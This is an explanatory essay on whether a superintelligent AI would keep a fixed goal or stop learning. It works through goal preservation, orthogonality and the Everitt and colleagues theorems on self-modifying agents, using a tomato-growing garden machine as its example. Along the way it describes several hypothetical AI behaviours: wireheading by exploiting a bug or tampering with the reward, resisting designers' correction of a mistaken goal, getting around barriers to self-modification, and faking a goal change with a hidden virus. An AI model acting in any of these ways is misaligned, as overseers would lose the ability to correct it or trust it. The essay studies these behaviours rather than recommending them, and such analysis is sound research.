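# Could a superintelligent AI stop learning or keep one goal forever?

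## What it would mean for an AI to stop learning or to have a fixed goal

Some researchers expect that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would keep one goal for as long as it existed. Others expect its goals to change as it learned, or doubt that a mind with an unalterable goal could become very intelligent in the first place. Researchers also disagree about whether a system could stop learning at some point and still outperform everyone else, and whether it might choose to stop. Both disputes draw on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine surpassing people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design better ones. If each version builds or becomes its successor, it matters what stays the same between them.

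People disagree partly because "fixed" can describe what an AI knows, the rule it acts by, or what it is trying to achieve.

### A machine that grows tomatoes

Suppose a household buys a machine to tend its vegetable garden, and its makers designed it to grow as many kilograms of tomatoes as possible, year after year. That is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Watering, keeping slugs off and finding out which variety suits the soil are instrumental goals, which it pursues only because they lead to tomatoes. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects an intelligent agent to change its instrumental goals routinely as it learns, and argues for stability only in final goals. A machine that stops watering in a wet summer has therefore changed only an instrumental goal.

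Theorists state a final goal precisely with a utility function, which gives each possible course of events a number for how well it serves the goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, calculate this number from scores for each period. Each period earns a score u between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is also between 0 and 1, so the whole course of events is worth u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on. Suppose the garden machine's score is the year's tomato crop as a share of the best possible crop, and γ is 0.9. Over two years, a half crop followed by a full one is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while a full crop followed by a half one is worth 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, so the machine slightly favours getting the larger crop first.

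The policy is the complete rule that determines the machine's next action from the whole record of its past actions and observations. That record goes back to the day of installation, and today's soil moisture is only the last entry.

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own program, policy or utility function. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will run at the next step. If it chooses its current one again, it stays unchanged. The garden machine might install a faster planning routine, which would change its policy. It might also overwrite the code that scores tomatoes, which would change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and can use it to enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever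 happens on the board.

### Three things that can stay fixed

If a household says its AI machine is "never changing", it could mean that the machine learns nothing new, that it follows the same policy, or that it still has the same goal, such as producing tomatoes. Any one of these can be true when the others are false.

A program that never changes can go on learning for ever. Consider a machine that tends a garden using Q-learning, a standard method for learning from reward. It keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action brings in each situation, and after each day it moves the estimate for the action it has just tried towards the result. In June, daily watering has the highest estimate. In August, after a bout of blight, less frequent watering does. The machine now behaves differently, though nobody has changed its program. Everitt and colleagues point out that a Q-learner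 does not modify its policy in their sense, because it follows one rule from history to action throughout. Only the map from the present situation to an action changes. Machine-learning writers often call this map the "policy", which makes the distinction easy to miss.

An AI's goal can stay the same while its policy changes. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

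A fixed policy can also contain a change of goal. "Grow tomatoes until the family asks for beans, then grow beans" is a single rule. It is partly a matter of description whether a machine that follows it has two goals in succession or one lasting goal of growing what the family asks for. Everitt and colleagues observe formally that, leaving self-modification aside, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives full marks whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. On that reading, every system with an unchanging policy has an unchanging goal, so saying that its goal is fixed adds nothing. To make a substantial claim, one has to specify the goal independently of the behaviour, for instance in kilograms of tomatoes, and then ask whether the machine continues to serve it.

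### When a system has stopped learning

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, show that a program can stay fixed while what it knows changes. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, the many internal numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay the same after release, and engineers then call them frozen. The model can still adapt to information in its current input. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) uses the common terms "in-weights learning" for learning during training and "in-context learning" for learning during use. If the garden machine ran on a frozen language model, its weights would hold nothing about this particular garden, but its input could include the garden diary. If the diary recorded that the south bed floods, the machine would plant elsewhere.

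Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a precise sense in which this resembles ordinary learning. They consider a piece of a network in which an attention layer, which draws in information from the context, feeds into a layer with a matrix of weights W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current word without the diary, and a′ its output with the diary. With the diary present, the next layer computes Wa′. The same result comes from removing the diary and adding to W the correction

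ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. Reading the diary has the same effect on the output as a small edit of the weights. No computer ever carries out that edit. It is a mathematical equivalent, it differs from word to word, and its effect lasts only while the diary stays in the input. Dherin and colleagues also recast a series of such corrections as steps of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, though they grant that any series of additive changes admits that description. How far this kind of learning reaches is another matter: *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even the most capable models in its tests could not reliably use new patterns that appeared only in the input.

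Freezing is also not clear-cut, because a running model can learn new facts while its released file stays the same. Developers often release a model with its weights rounded to a coarse grid, which leaves an unused gap around each stored value. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to store new facts by adjusting the weights within those gaps, so that rounding them again returns exactly the released values. On published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma model families, the method stored 83–99% of a collection of real facts.

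Whether a system has stopped learning therefore depends on what we hold constant, and Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) build that into their definition in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a set of base behaviours, each a rule that maps history to action, and treat an agent as if it were switching among them in response to experience. An agent has stopped learning relative to that set if it eventually settles on one of these behaviours and follows it exactly from then on. If it would never settle, whatever it experienced, it is a continual learner.

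Whether a Q-learning agent stops learning depends on its step size, which determines how far each new result moves its estimates. The agent keeps adjusting indefinitely if the step size is constant, but eventually settles if it shrinks to zero. Abel and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in an artificial world that switched at random among ten sets of rules, and the one that settled earned less reward.

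Under this definition, whether a system counts as learning can depend on which set of base behaviours it is compared with. If the set contains only fixed watering timetables, the garden machine may keep switching between them for as long as the weather remains unpredictable. If the set includes the machine's entire Q-learning program, the machine has acted like one member of the set since the first day and has never learned anything. Abel and colleagues accept this but argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because designers work with a particular architecture and limited memory and computation. For a neural network, the natural set is all the possible settings of its weights, and by that standard a frozen model has stopped learning. If the set contains only replies that ignore the earlier conversation, the same model could be called a learner. Both descriptions are correct,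 and much of the apparent disagreement about "AI that no longer learns" comes from people assuming different base behaviours.

### What "superior" can mean

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) notes that people call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for her competence. He attributes to this double meaning the fact that many people would hesitate to call a system intelligent if it no longer learned. If a drug kept the expert from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems in her field, and her colleagues would still recognise her intelligence. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence, since each released version of a system can stay unchanged.

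Superintelligence is usually defined in terms of competence, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and is quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). It does not require the intellect to still be learning. But mastering an unfamiliar subject is presumably a domain of interest too, and a system that could not do so would have at least one serious gap.

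Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, object to the assumption behind such definitions that intelligence falls on a single scale, with narrow programs at the bottom, people somewhere in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are many kinds of goals and environments. Anyone who wants one number for all of them must first sort tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. For any model that scores a system this way, another about equally plausible model will score it quite differently. A machine that grows more crops than any farmer in the county but cannot hold a conversation is neither above nor below the farmers on any natural scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep combining superhuman ability with strange failures,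 and they consider a system that beats people at virtually everything much less likely.

Even if their objection is right, we can still call a system "superior" as long as we say what it is superior at and to whom. One system can be better than another at every task on a stated list, which requires no common scale. Or it can win wherever the two compete. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this second sense and assumes that people would be completely unable to compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. The competitive sense is more useful for questions about permanence because it compares a system with a particular rival at a particular time. For example, a garden machine that stops learning this year may keep all its skill and still fall behind next year's model.

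### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so even a highly capable AI could devote itself to tomatoes, odd as that may seem. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a possible agent, including one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

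Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This is narrower than wisdom or what some philosophers call rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is enough for Bostrom's thesis. The thesis also fits David Hume's view that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if beliefs can motivate action by themselves, it would be enough if a sufficiently strong standing desire could override that motivation.

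Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis in full and still expect an AI's goals to change, because the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how long they last. Showing that a brilliant AI could have the goal of growing tomatoes does not show that it would keep that goal after a century of study, or after redesigning itself a thousand times. Bostrom notes that such an agent might not be easy to build. He also grants that minds able to modify themselves may face further constraints. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He argues separately for lasting goals, on the grounds that an agent will do more for its present goal if it still has that goal later, but he lists several exceptions.

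### Four questions and five views

Permanence raises four questions. The first is whether a rational agent would choose it. A garden machine with access to its own code could keep its goal of growing tomatoes, replace it with an easier one, or switch off its own learning to protect it. The second is whether people could impose permanence by freezing the machine's weights or by training the goal in so firmly that nothing later changed it. The third is whether the goal would last through repeated rewriting and through discoveries that might call into question what the machine counts as a tomato. The fourth is whether a machine made permanent in this way would still be superintelligent.

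Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An agent might try to keep its goal and still lose it through a copying error. People might stop a system from learning, and a rival might then overtake it within a year.

Five views compete over these questions:

- A capable agent keeps its final goal while it goes on learning, because a later self with a different goal would do less for the present one.
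- Reason does not forbid giving up a goal, so an agent could drop or replace its final goal without making any mistake.
- Better understanding changes goals, so an agent that learns enough about the world and about itself will revise what it pursues.
- A fixed goal limits intelligence, because a mind that can grow without limit must also be able to outgrow its purposes.
- Guarding a goal can mean refusing to learn or improve, a possibility that Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, raises against the assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves.

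## The view that a capable agent keeps its goal while it learns

The argument for expecting an agent to keep its goal is that it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Suppose the garden machine can read and rewrite its own code, and someone shows it how to replace its goal of growing tomatoes with one of growing beans. Its goal is still to grow tomatoes when it makes the decision, and it predicts that a bean-growing version of itself would dig up the tomato beds, so it leaves the code alone. It can reject the change simply because fewer tomatoes would grow, the same reason it would reject watering the beds with brine, without any attachment to its own character.

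### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI systems of any design. He called the results "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he deliberately assumed little about intelligence, only that an intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software or hardware. These changes matter more than most because they affect everything the system does afterwards. The benefits of a better learning algorithm and the harm from a small error in the goal both last forever. Omohundro therefore expects the system to study itself closely and work out exactly what its goals are before it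 changes anything.

The agent uses its present goal to score the future it expects from each option, and changing the goal is one of those options. If it made that change, its later self would put all its skill into the new goal and would serve the old one only by accident or where the two overlapped. That future usually scores lower than one in which the goal stays the same, so the agent keeps its present goal. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted. In a milder case from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), someone tries to add checkers to a chess robot's goal, and the robot resists because it would play less chess.

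In the best-known illustration, a person refuses a pill that would change what he wants. Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, remarked in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people live. The more familiar version is about Gandhi. In *Preference stability*, an article on the website LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, which he regards as bad.

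The story is persuasive partly because most readers agree with Gandhi about murder, but the argument does not depend on that agreement. Gandhi refuses the pill because he predicts what it would lead him to do and objects to that now. By the same reasoning, a committed killer would refuse a pill that made him gentle. *Preference stability* draws the parallel with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It would reject any change that made it stop wanting paperclips, and if it built other agents, it would build only ones with similar utility functions.

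Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do, but a real agent might lack such knowledge. *Preference stability* grants that less advanced agents might not understand which changes to themselves lead to which outcomes. Such an agent would want to improve itself without changing its preferences, but it might not know how.

Bostrom calls this reason for keeping a final goal "goal-content integrity". He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but they have good instrumental reasons to do it. He also thinks that goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software agents could copy themselves, switch bodies and swap memories, so an agent might care little whether a particular copy kept running, as long as something kept pursuing its goal.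 If the garden machine could hand over to a better machine with the same goal of producing tomatoes, being scrapped wouldn't harm that goal.

All of this assumes the agent has a definite goal to preserve. But its designers may have buried its goals in a complicated algorithm, or given it several that conflict. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify and reconcile their goals. He describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would drive in circles, using time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that is safe from such losses must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would look for these weaknesses before any rival found them, and would repair them if the repair didn't take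 too many resources.

Bostrom is less sure of the general principle. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, can save itself the effort of making its beliefs coherent. He is writing about beliefs, but a similar reply seems to work for preferences, since an agent with circular preferences loses nothing until it makes a full circle of trades. The argument for goal preservation therefore supports the claim that an agent with a clear goal will keep it more strongly than it supports the prediction that every capable system will come to have one.

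### Whether a brilliant agent could have such a goal at all

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong claims that a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any goal, with two exceptions. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complicated for the agent to handle, since an agent that needed twenty years each time it checked its goal could hardly function as an intelligent being. These exceptions narrow Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Armstrong considers false if taken literally. His claim matters here because an argument for keeping odd goals would have little application if highly intelligent agents could have only a few goals.

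Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. We can define a reward signal for any measurable goal, and so describe a supremely capable agent with that goal. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, so Armstrong uses something like AIXI only as an imaginary designer. We give the designer a goal, such as growing as many tomatoes as possible, and ask it to design an AI that could run in our world and pursue that goal. Because the designer has unlimited intelligence and resources, it designs the most effective AI possible for the purpose. This AI could exist even though its designer could not, which is enough for the thesis.

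Anyone who denies this for some goal G must hold that no efficient real-world program with goal G can exist. Armstrong spells out what this commits them to:

- The imaginary designer would fail, whatever its resources.
- A human society with strong motivation, huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail too.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train such a program, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.
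- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so itself, since Armstrong counts the society as an algorithm as well. The same would hold for any alien society.

He also describes a way to build such an agent out of parts. An "Oracle" would be a superintelligent AI that only answered questions about the world. If someone connected it to an AI of human ability with goal G, the weaker AI could use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action that best achieved G. Together they would form a superintelligent system with goal G. Anyone who thinks this is impossible would have to believe that nobody could build an Oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

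The thought experiment does not prove that the designer would succeed. Someone who believes that very deep understanding brings its own goals will predict that the designer fails, and Armstrong can only show how much else that person must then deny. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that people could actually build. For those, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence by itself constrains an agent's goals very little.

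Armstrong also leaves aside whether goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. He relies on Omohundro to argue that goals would last. He considers an agent with goal G that is making itself more intelligent or building a more intelligent successor. If every superintelligence ended up with one of a few goals, this agent would fail to preserve G even if it foresaw the problem and tried everything it could think of. Armstrong finds that very unlikely. He adds that if designers miss their target through accident or faulty work, we should expect a wide scatter of goals rather than agreement on a few. This is a fair reply to people who expect all intelligent minds to agree eventually, but it gives less support to the view that goals last, because accidents could still change them.

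### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Closest stable alternative preferences*, an online post about AI control, describes the stability of agents that maximise expected utility as "almost a theorem", then lists caveats. Everitt and colleagues, who proved theorems on the subject, found that two agents with the same beliefs and the same utility function can value the same rewrite of their own code quite differently, depending on how their designers defined "value".

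Everitt and colleagues let the agent in their model modify itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but it makes a reassuring result stronger, because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when all of them are available will also refrain when only some are. They judge the agent's performance by its original utility function, u₁, which they assume captures what the designers wanted.

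The three types of agent differ in which utility function they use to score the future and which policy they expect to choose their future actions. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it changes its code. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects whatever policy it has installed to choose its actions.

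Let h be the history so far, a the action under consideration (including any rewrite), and h′ the history one step later. Q is the value the agent puts on the action, E is the average over what it might observe, and V is the value of everything after that step. The subscript t marks what the agent has now, and t+1 marks what it will have after the action.

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

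Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

For the ignorant and realistic agents, V uses the present utility function uₜ at every later step, while for the hedonistic agent it uses each new utility function as it arrives. The hedonistic result is the same whether or not that agent foresees its future policy correctly, so the formula just has π.

The chess program that could use a bug to set its own utility to 1 illustrates the effect. Everitt and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that γ is 0.9 and that playing without the bug earns an average of 0.6 a step. A constant score s has a total value of s + γs + γ²s + … = s/(1 − γ), so playing without the bug is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6. After the rewrite, every move scores 1, so the program has no reason to look for good moves, and its play falls to, say, 0.1 a step by the original standard.

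| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1/0.1 = 10 | Makes the rewrite |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6/0.1 = 6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.1/0.1 = 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent counts the perfect score it will give itself after the rewrite. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well after the rewrite, so the two options look equally good to it. The realistic agent foresees that it would play chess badly after the rewrite, and it judges that outcome as bad by its current goal.

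Theorems 14 to 16 generalise the three rows of the table. Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic agent. Let π′ be a policy that always sets the utility function to 1. Then for every policy π and every history h,

V(h, π) ≤ V(h, π′) = 1/(1 − γ).

No score can exceed 1, so no policy can beat one that guarantees a 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues worry most about this type. In the worst case, the agent would aim only to survive and keep receiving its false scores, and people might struggle to stop it. In a more benign case, it would be indifferent to being switched off.

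For the ignorant agent, Theorem 15 compares two policies, π and π̃, that are identical except that they make different modifications at one point. As long as the policies involved take no notice of past modifications,

V(h, π̃) = V(h, π).

The agent has no desire to harm itself, but it could damage its own circuitry or install a useless policy because it calculates that it would lose nothing by doing so.

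Theorem 16 is the formal version of goal preservation. Suppose a realistic agent starts with a policy π₁ that is optimal by its original utility function, and let πₜ be whatever policy it is running at a later time t, after any number of rewrites. Then for every sequence of observations,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the realistic value under the original utility function u₁. In other words, the action that the current policy picks is always as good, by the original standard, as the one the first policy would have picked. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose today's policy is optimal and is choosing tomorrow's. If a candidate would act worse after even one possible observation, then handing over to it lowers the expected value, because the agent gives every observation some probability. Keeping π₁ would have been better, so an optimal policy does not choose that candidate.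 Tomorrow's policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning covers the day after.

Under the theorem, the agent can change itself, provided the change is harmless. Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties at random. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so a new policy might contain terrible instructions for circumstances that should never arise.

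A realistic agent can still cheat without changing its utility function. The chess program's utility is the reward it receives through the interface, so it could tamper with the program that sends the reward. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover this. Omohundro gave the related example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly, but this would not help if its goal is to win games in the world.

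### What the result depends on

Almost by definition, a realistic agent performs well according to its original utility function, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because its value function measures this. The theorem also shows that its later policies perform equally well. Both results depend on what the designers build in at the start.

The agent must foresee what its changes will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that it knows which actions will modify it and how, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A machine may understand gardening well, but if it doesn't know that a certain command overwrites its scoring code, it is in the same position as the ignorant agent when it considers that command.

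The agent must also judge the future by its present utility function. Intelligence alone does not guarantee this, since the hedonistic chess program could plan just as well as the realistic one. This is the weakest step in the argument from the theorem to Omohundro's forecast about nearly all powerful AI systems. The argument needs some reason to think that designers will build realistic agents, or that other agents will become realistic. Everitt and colleagues note that many general AI systems rely on reinforcement learning, where an agent that optimises its score at each step has an incentive to change the scoring.

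The proof also requires perfect optimisation, because each policy must choose a flawless successor. If each choice fell slightly short, the losses could build up over many rewrites.

Finally, Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function scores only what happens in the world, and that the agent's observations do not depend on its code. These assumptions exclude agents that have goals about their own goals, and agents whose rivals can read their code and treat them differently because of it. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions like these.

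Where the assumptions hold, the result is good only if the designers chose the right goal. If they made a mistake in u₁ and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Armstrong (2015) describes the same difficulty in *Motivated Value Selection* for agents meant to learn their values as they operate, since most values an agent might have along the way would lead it to block further updates.

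### Why the agent goes on learning

An agent that protects its utility function this carefully can still change its mind about everything else. As the garden machine records more observations, its forecasts and best action change, but it still scores each year by the size of the crop.

The fixed goal also gives the machine a reason to seek knowledge. Bostrom cites the standard measure of information's value, which is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose the garden's soil is equally likely to be clay or sand. One variety of tomato would yield 0.8 of the best possible crop in clay and 0.2 in sand, and another would yield 0.4 in clay and 0.6 in sand. Without a soil test, either variety gives an average of 0.5. With a test, the machine can plant the right variety and expects (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. The test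 is worth 0.2 of the best possible crop, and the machine will run it if doing so reduces the crop by less than that.

By this measure, information never has negative value, because the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom warns that the calculation leaves out several practical matters. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, an agent's final goal might involve being ignorant of certain facts, and other agents might be able to see what it knows. A fact that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to it. So an agent with a fixed goal learns selectively, and the garden machine, for example, may never learn the result of a football match.

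Improvements to an agent's methods pass the same test. Everitt and colleagues considered a utility function that would punish every self-modification, but saw that it would also rule out useful ones, such as a change that made the agent compute faster and left its behaviour essentially the same. Theorem 16 shows that the punishment is unnecessary, because a realistic agent already rejects the harmful changes. Bostrom expects an agent to want greater intelligence most if it has very ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future as it wished.

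Omohundro goes further and thinks it is hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. If designers denied a system access to its own code, it would look for a way around the barrier. Even a built-in revulsion against changing itself might not be enough, because the system could build other agents to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top of its own and modify that. This assumes that improvement always serves the system's goal, which is not always true even in the formal model. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring if it expected the losses from exploration to exceed the gains.

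People seem less protective of their goals than the agents in these arguments. Bostrom observes that we often appear happy to let our final goals and values drift, and suggests that this may often be because we don't know precisely what they are. We want our beliefs about our goals to improve as we get to know ourselves, and this can look like a change of goal to an outside observer. A machine whose designers specified its goal in kilograms of tomatoes would have much less to learn about what its goal is.

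## The view that reason does not forbid giving up a goal

An agent that judges every change by its present goal will usually keep that goal, but sometimes it could achieve the goal better by giving it up. Suppose a neighbour controls the garden's only water supply and can read the garden machine's code. He will cut off the water unless the machine comes to care about his roses as much as about tomatoes. The machine may well grow more tomatoes if it agrees. Some philosophers go further and argue that an agent could give up its goal without any such gain and still make no mistake in reasoning.

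### Exceptions to goal preservation

Omohundro describes three situations in which an agent would want to change its utility function. The agent might have preferences about the utility function itself, or storing the function might take up a lot of resources. Other agents might also treat it better if it had a different one. For example, an agent could deter an attack by making itself want revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, then proving this to its opponent.

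Bostrom gives a similar list. For example, an agent whose final goal includes becoming compassionate has a reason to give itself compassion. He adds that other agents may care what an agent wants, so it could gain by changing its goals to please them.

The exception for storage is minor, because an agent would discard only those parts of its goal that it expected to use very rarely. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an AI that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. If someone proves the conjecture, the AI can keep the same goal, because it already covered both cases. At most it might delete the part that applied if the conjecture was false, to save memory.

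The exception for dealings with other agents is much broader, and Miller and colleagues devote most of their paper to it. They argue that an AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to better outcomes, as judged by its current function. Normally, this requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of what it wants. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have little reason to change its utility function.

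Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's old goal can favour adopting a new one. In their example, a villain has a "neuroscanner" that reads utility functions, and he will destroy everything the AI values unless it adopts a new one. The AI can't satisfy him by keeping its old goal and acting as if it had changed, because he can scan its utility function. The best action by the standard of the old goal is therefore to replace it.

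### A promise to Alice

In a less violent case, Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. They give no figures, so suppose the AI is the garden machine and Alice owns a well. The machine will grow 10 crates of tomatoes if she shares her water and 4 if she doesn't, so it promises her 3 crates in return for the water. But once it has the water, it will end up with 7 crates if it keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't, so it will break the promise. Alice foresees this and refuses, and the machine ends up with 4 crates.

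Now suppose the machine adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 5 whenever it breaks its word. After Alice has shared her water, breaking the promise is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it is worth 7, so the machine keeps it. If Alice can inspect the new code, she will share the water. The machine ends up with 7 crates instead of 4, which is better by its original utility function. Any penalty above 3 would have the same effect.

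This is a real change of goal, because once the water has been delivered, the original machine would keep all 10 crates, while the altered one hands over 3. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues does not cover this case, because Alice reads the machine's code before she decides.

A reputation for honesty might give Alice enough assurance if she and the machine dealt with each other every year. Miller and colleagues doubt that this would always work, partly because the short-term gain from cheating may be too large. Reputation also gives less assurance when a machine can modify itself, because after cheating it could win back trust by visibly rewriting itself. If everyone knew that the machine could make itself honest, its failure to do so would look suspicious.

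But Alice only needs to know that the machine will pay. A contract that someone else enforced, or a policy that the machine could not later revise, would get her the same 3 crates without changing what the machine wants. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent should also keep such a promise when others can predict its decision. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters to cases like these, but they don't pursue it. Their examples therefore show that changing a goal can benefit an agent, but not how often it could get the same benefit from a commitment that left its goal unchanged.

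An AI could discourage blackmail in a similar way. If it gave itself an enormous penalty for giving in, and potential blackmailers could see this, they would have nothing to gain by threatening it. But blackmail is hard to define. The AI would have to distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

In their oddest case, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies who will try to hurt it. It changes its utility function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm, and makes this known. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which increases the total number of paperclips, as the AI originally wanted.

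### How far the goal could drift

A series of goal changes can end in disaster by the agent's original standard even if the agent approves each change at the time. Miller and colleagues describe an alliance between an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. So that they can trust each other, both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to the two products. They then meet a more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

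Suppose that war would leave the allies with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave them with 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared utility function, war is worth 5 + 5 = 10 and giving in is worth 15, so they give in. The AI that originally valued only paperclips now chooses an outcome with none, although its original goal would have favored the 10 paperclips from war.

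The AI could have protected itself by including in its first change a rule against any later change to its utility function that scored worse under the original one. But the thumbtack AI would then have had less reason to trust it, because its original preference for paperclips could still override its new preference for thumbtacks. The more firmly an agent protects its original goal, the less it can gain by appearing to have given it up.

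Since a real change has disadvantages, an agent would do better still if it could fake one. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus near its code that would later restore its old utility function. The altered agent would not want this, so it would search itself for such traps. Other agents would want evidence that the change was real, and evidence that is hard to fake may be difficult to provide. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that even current AI systems are hard to interpret.

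Miller and colleagues think that under extreme competition, AIs might converge on almost the same utility function, one that helped them outcompete their peers, with only a small weight left for whatever each had originally wanted. They present this as a challenge to what they call strong orthogonality, the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. It does not challenge the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. The argument relies on imagined games between AIs, so it shows how a goal might change under pressure but not how likely such pressure is.

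### The timing problem

In all these cases, the agent replaces its goal because it expects this to serve the old goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that the agent does not need this justification to give up its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing those ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument to apply to agents with almost any goal, including goals that nobody could give a reason for, so they must rely on means-rationality alone.

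Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to a goal only if the agent has that goal. In an example from Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella that isn't full of holes, but someone who wants to get wet does not. According to Sharadin, almost all philosophers accept this view of instrumental reasons.

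Southan and colleagues apply the point to an agent whose goals change over time. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody offers her any on Monday after she makes her decision, and on Tuesday eating cake is no longer her goal. They argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time. This is the timing problem for the view that means-rationality requires an agent to keep its goal.

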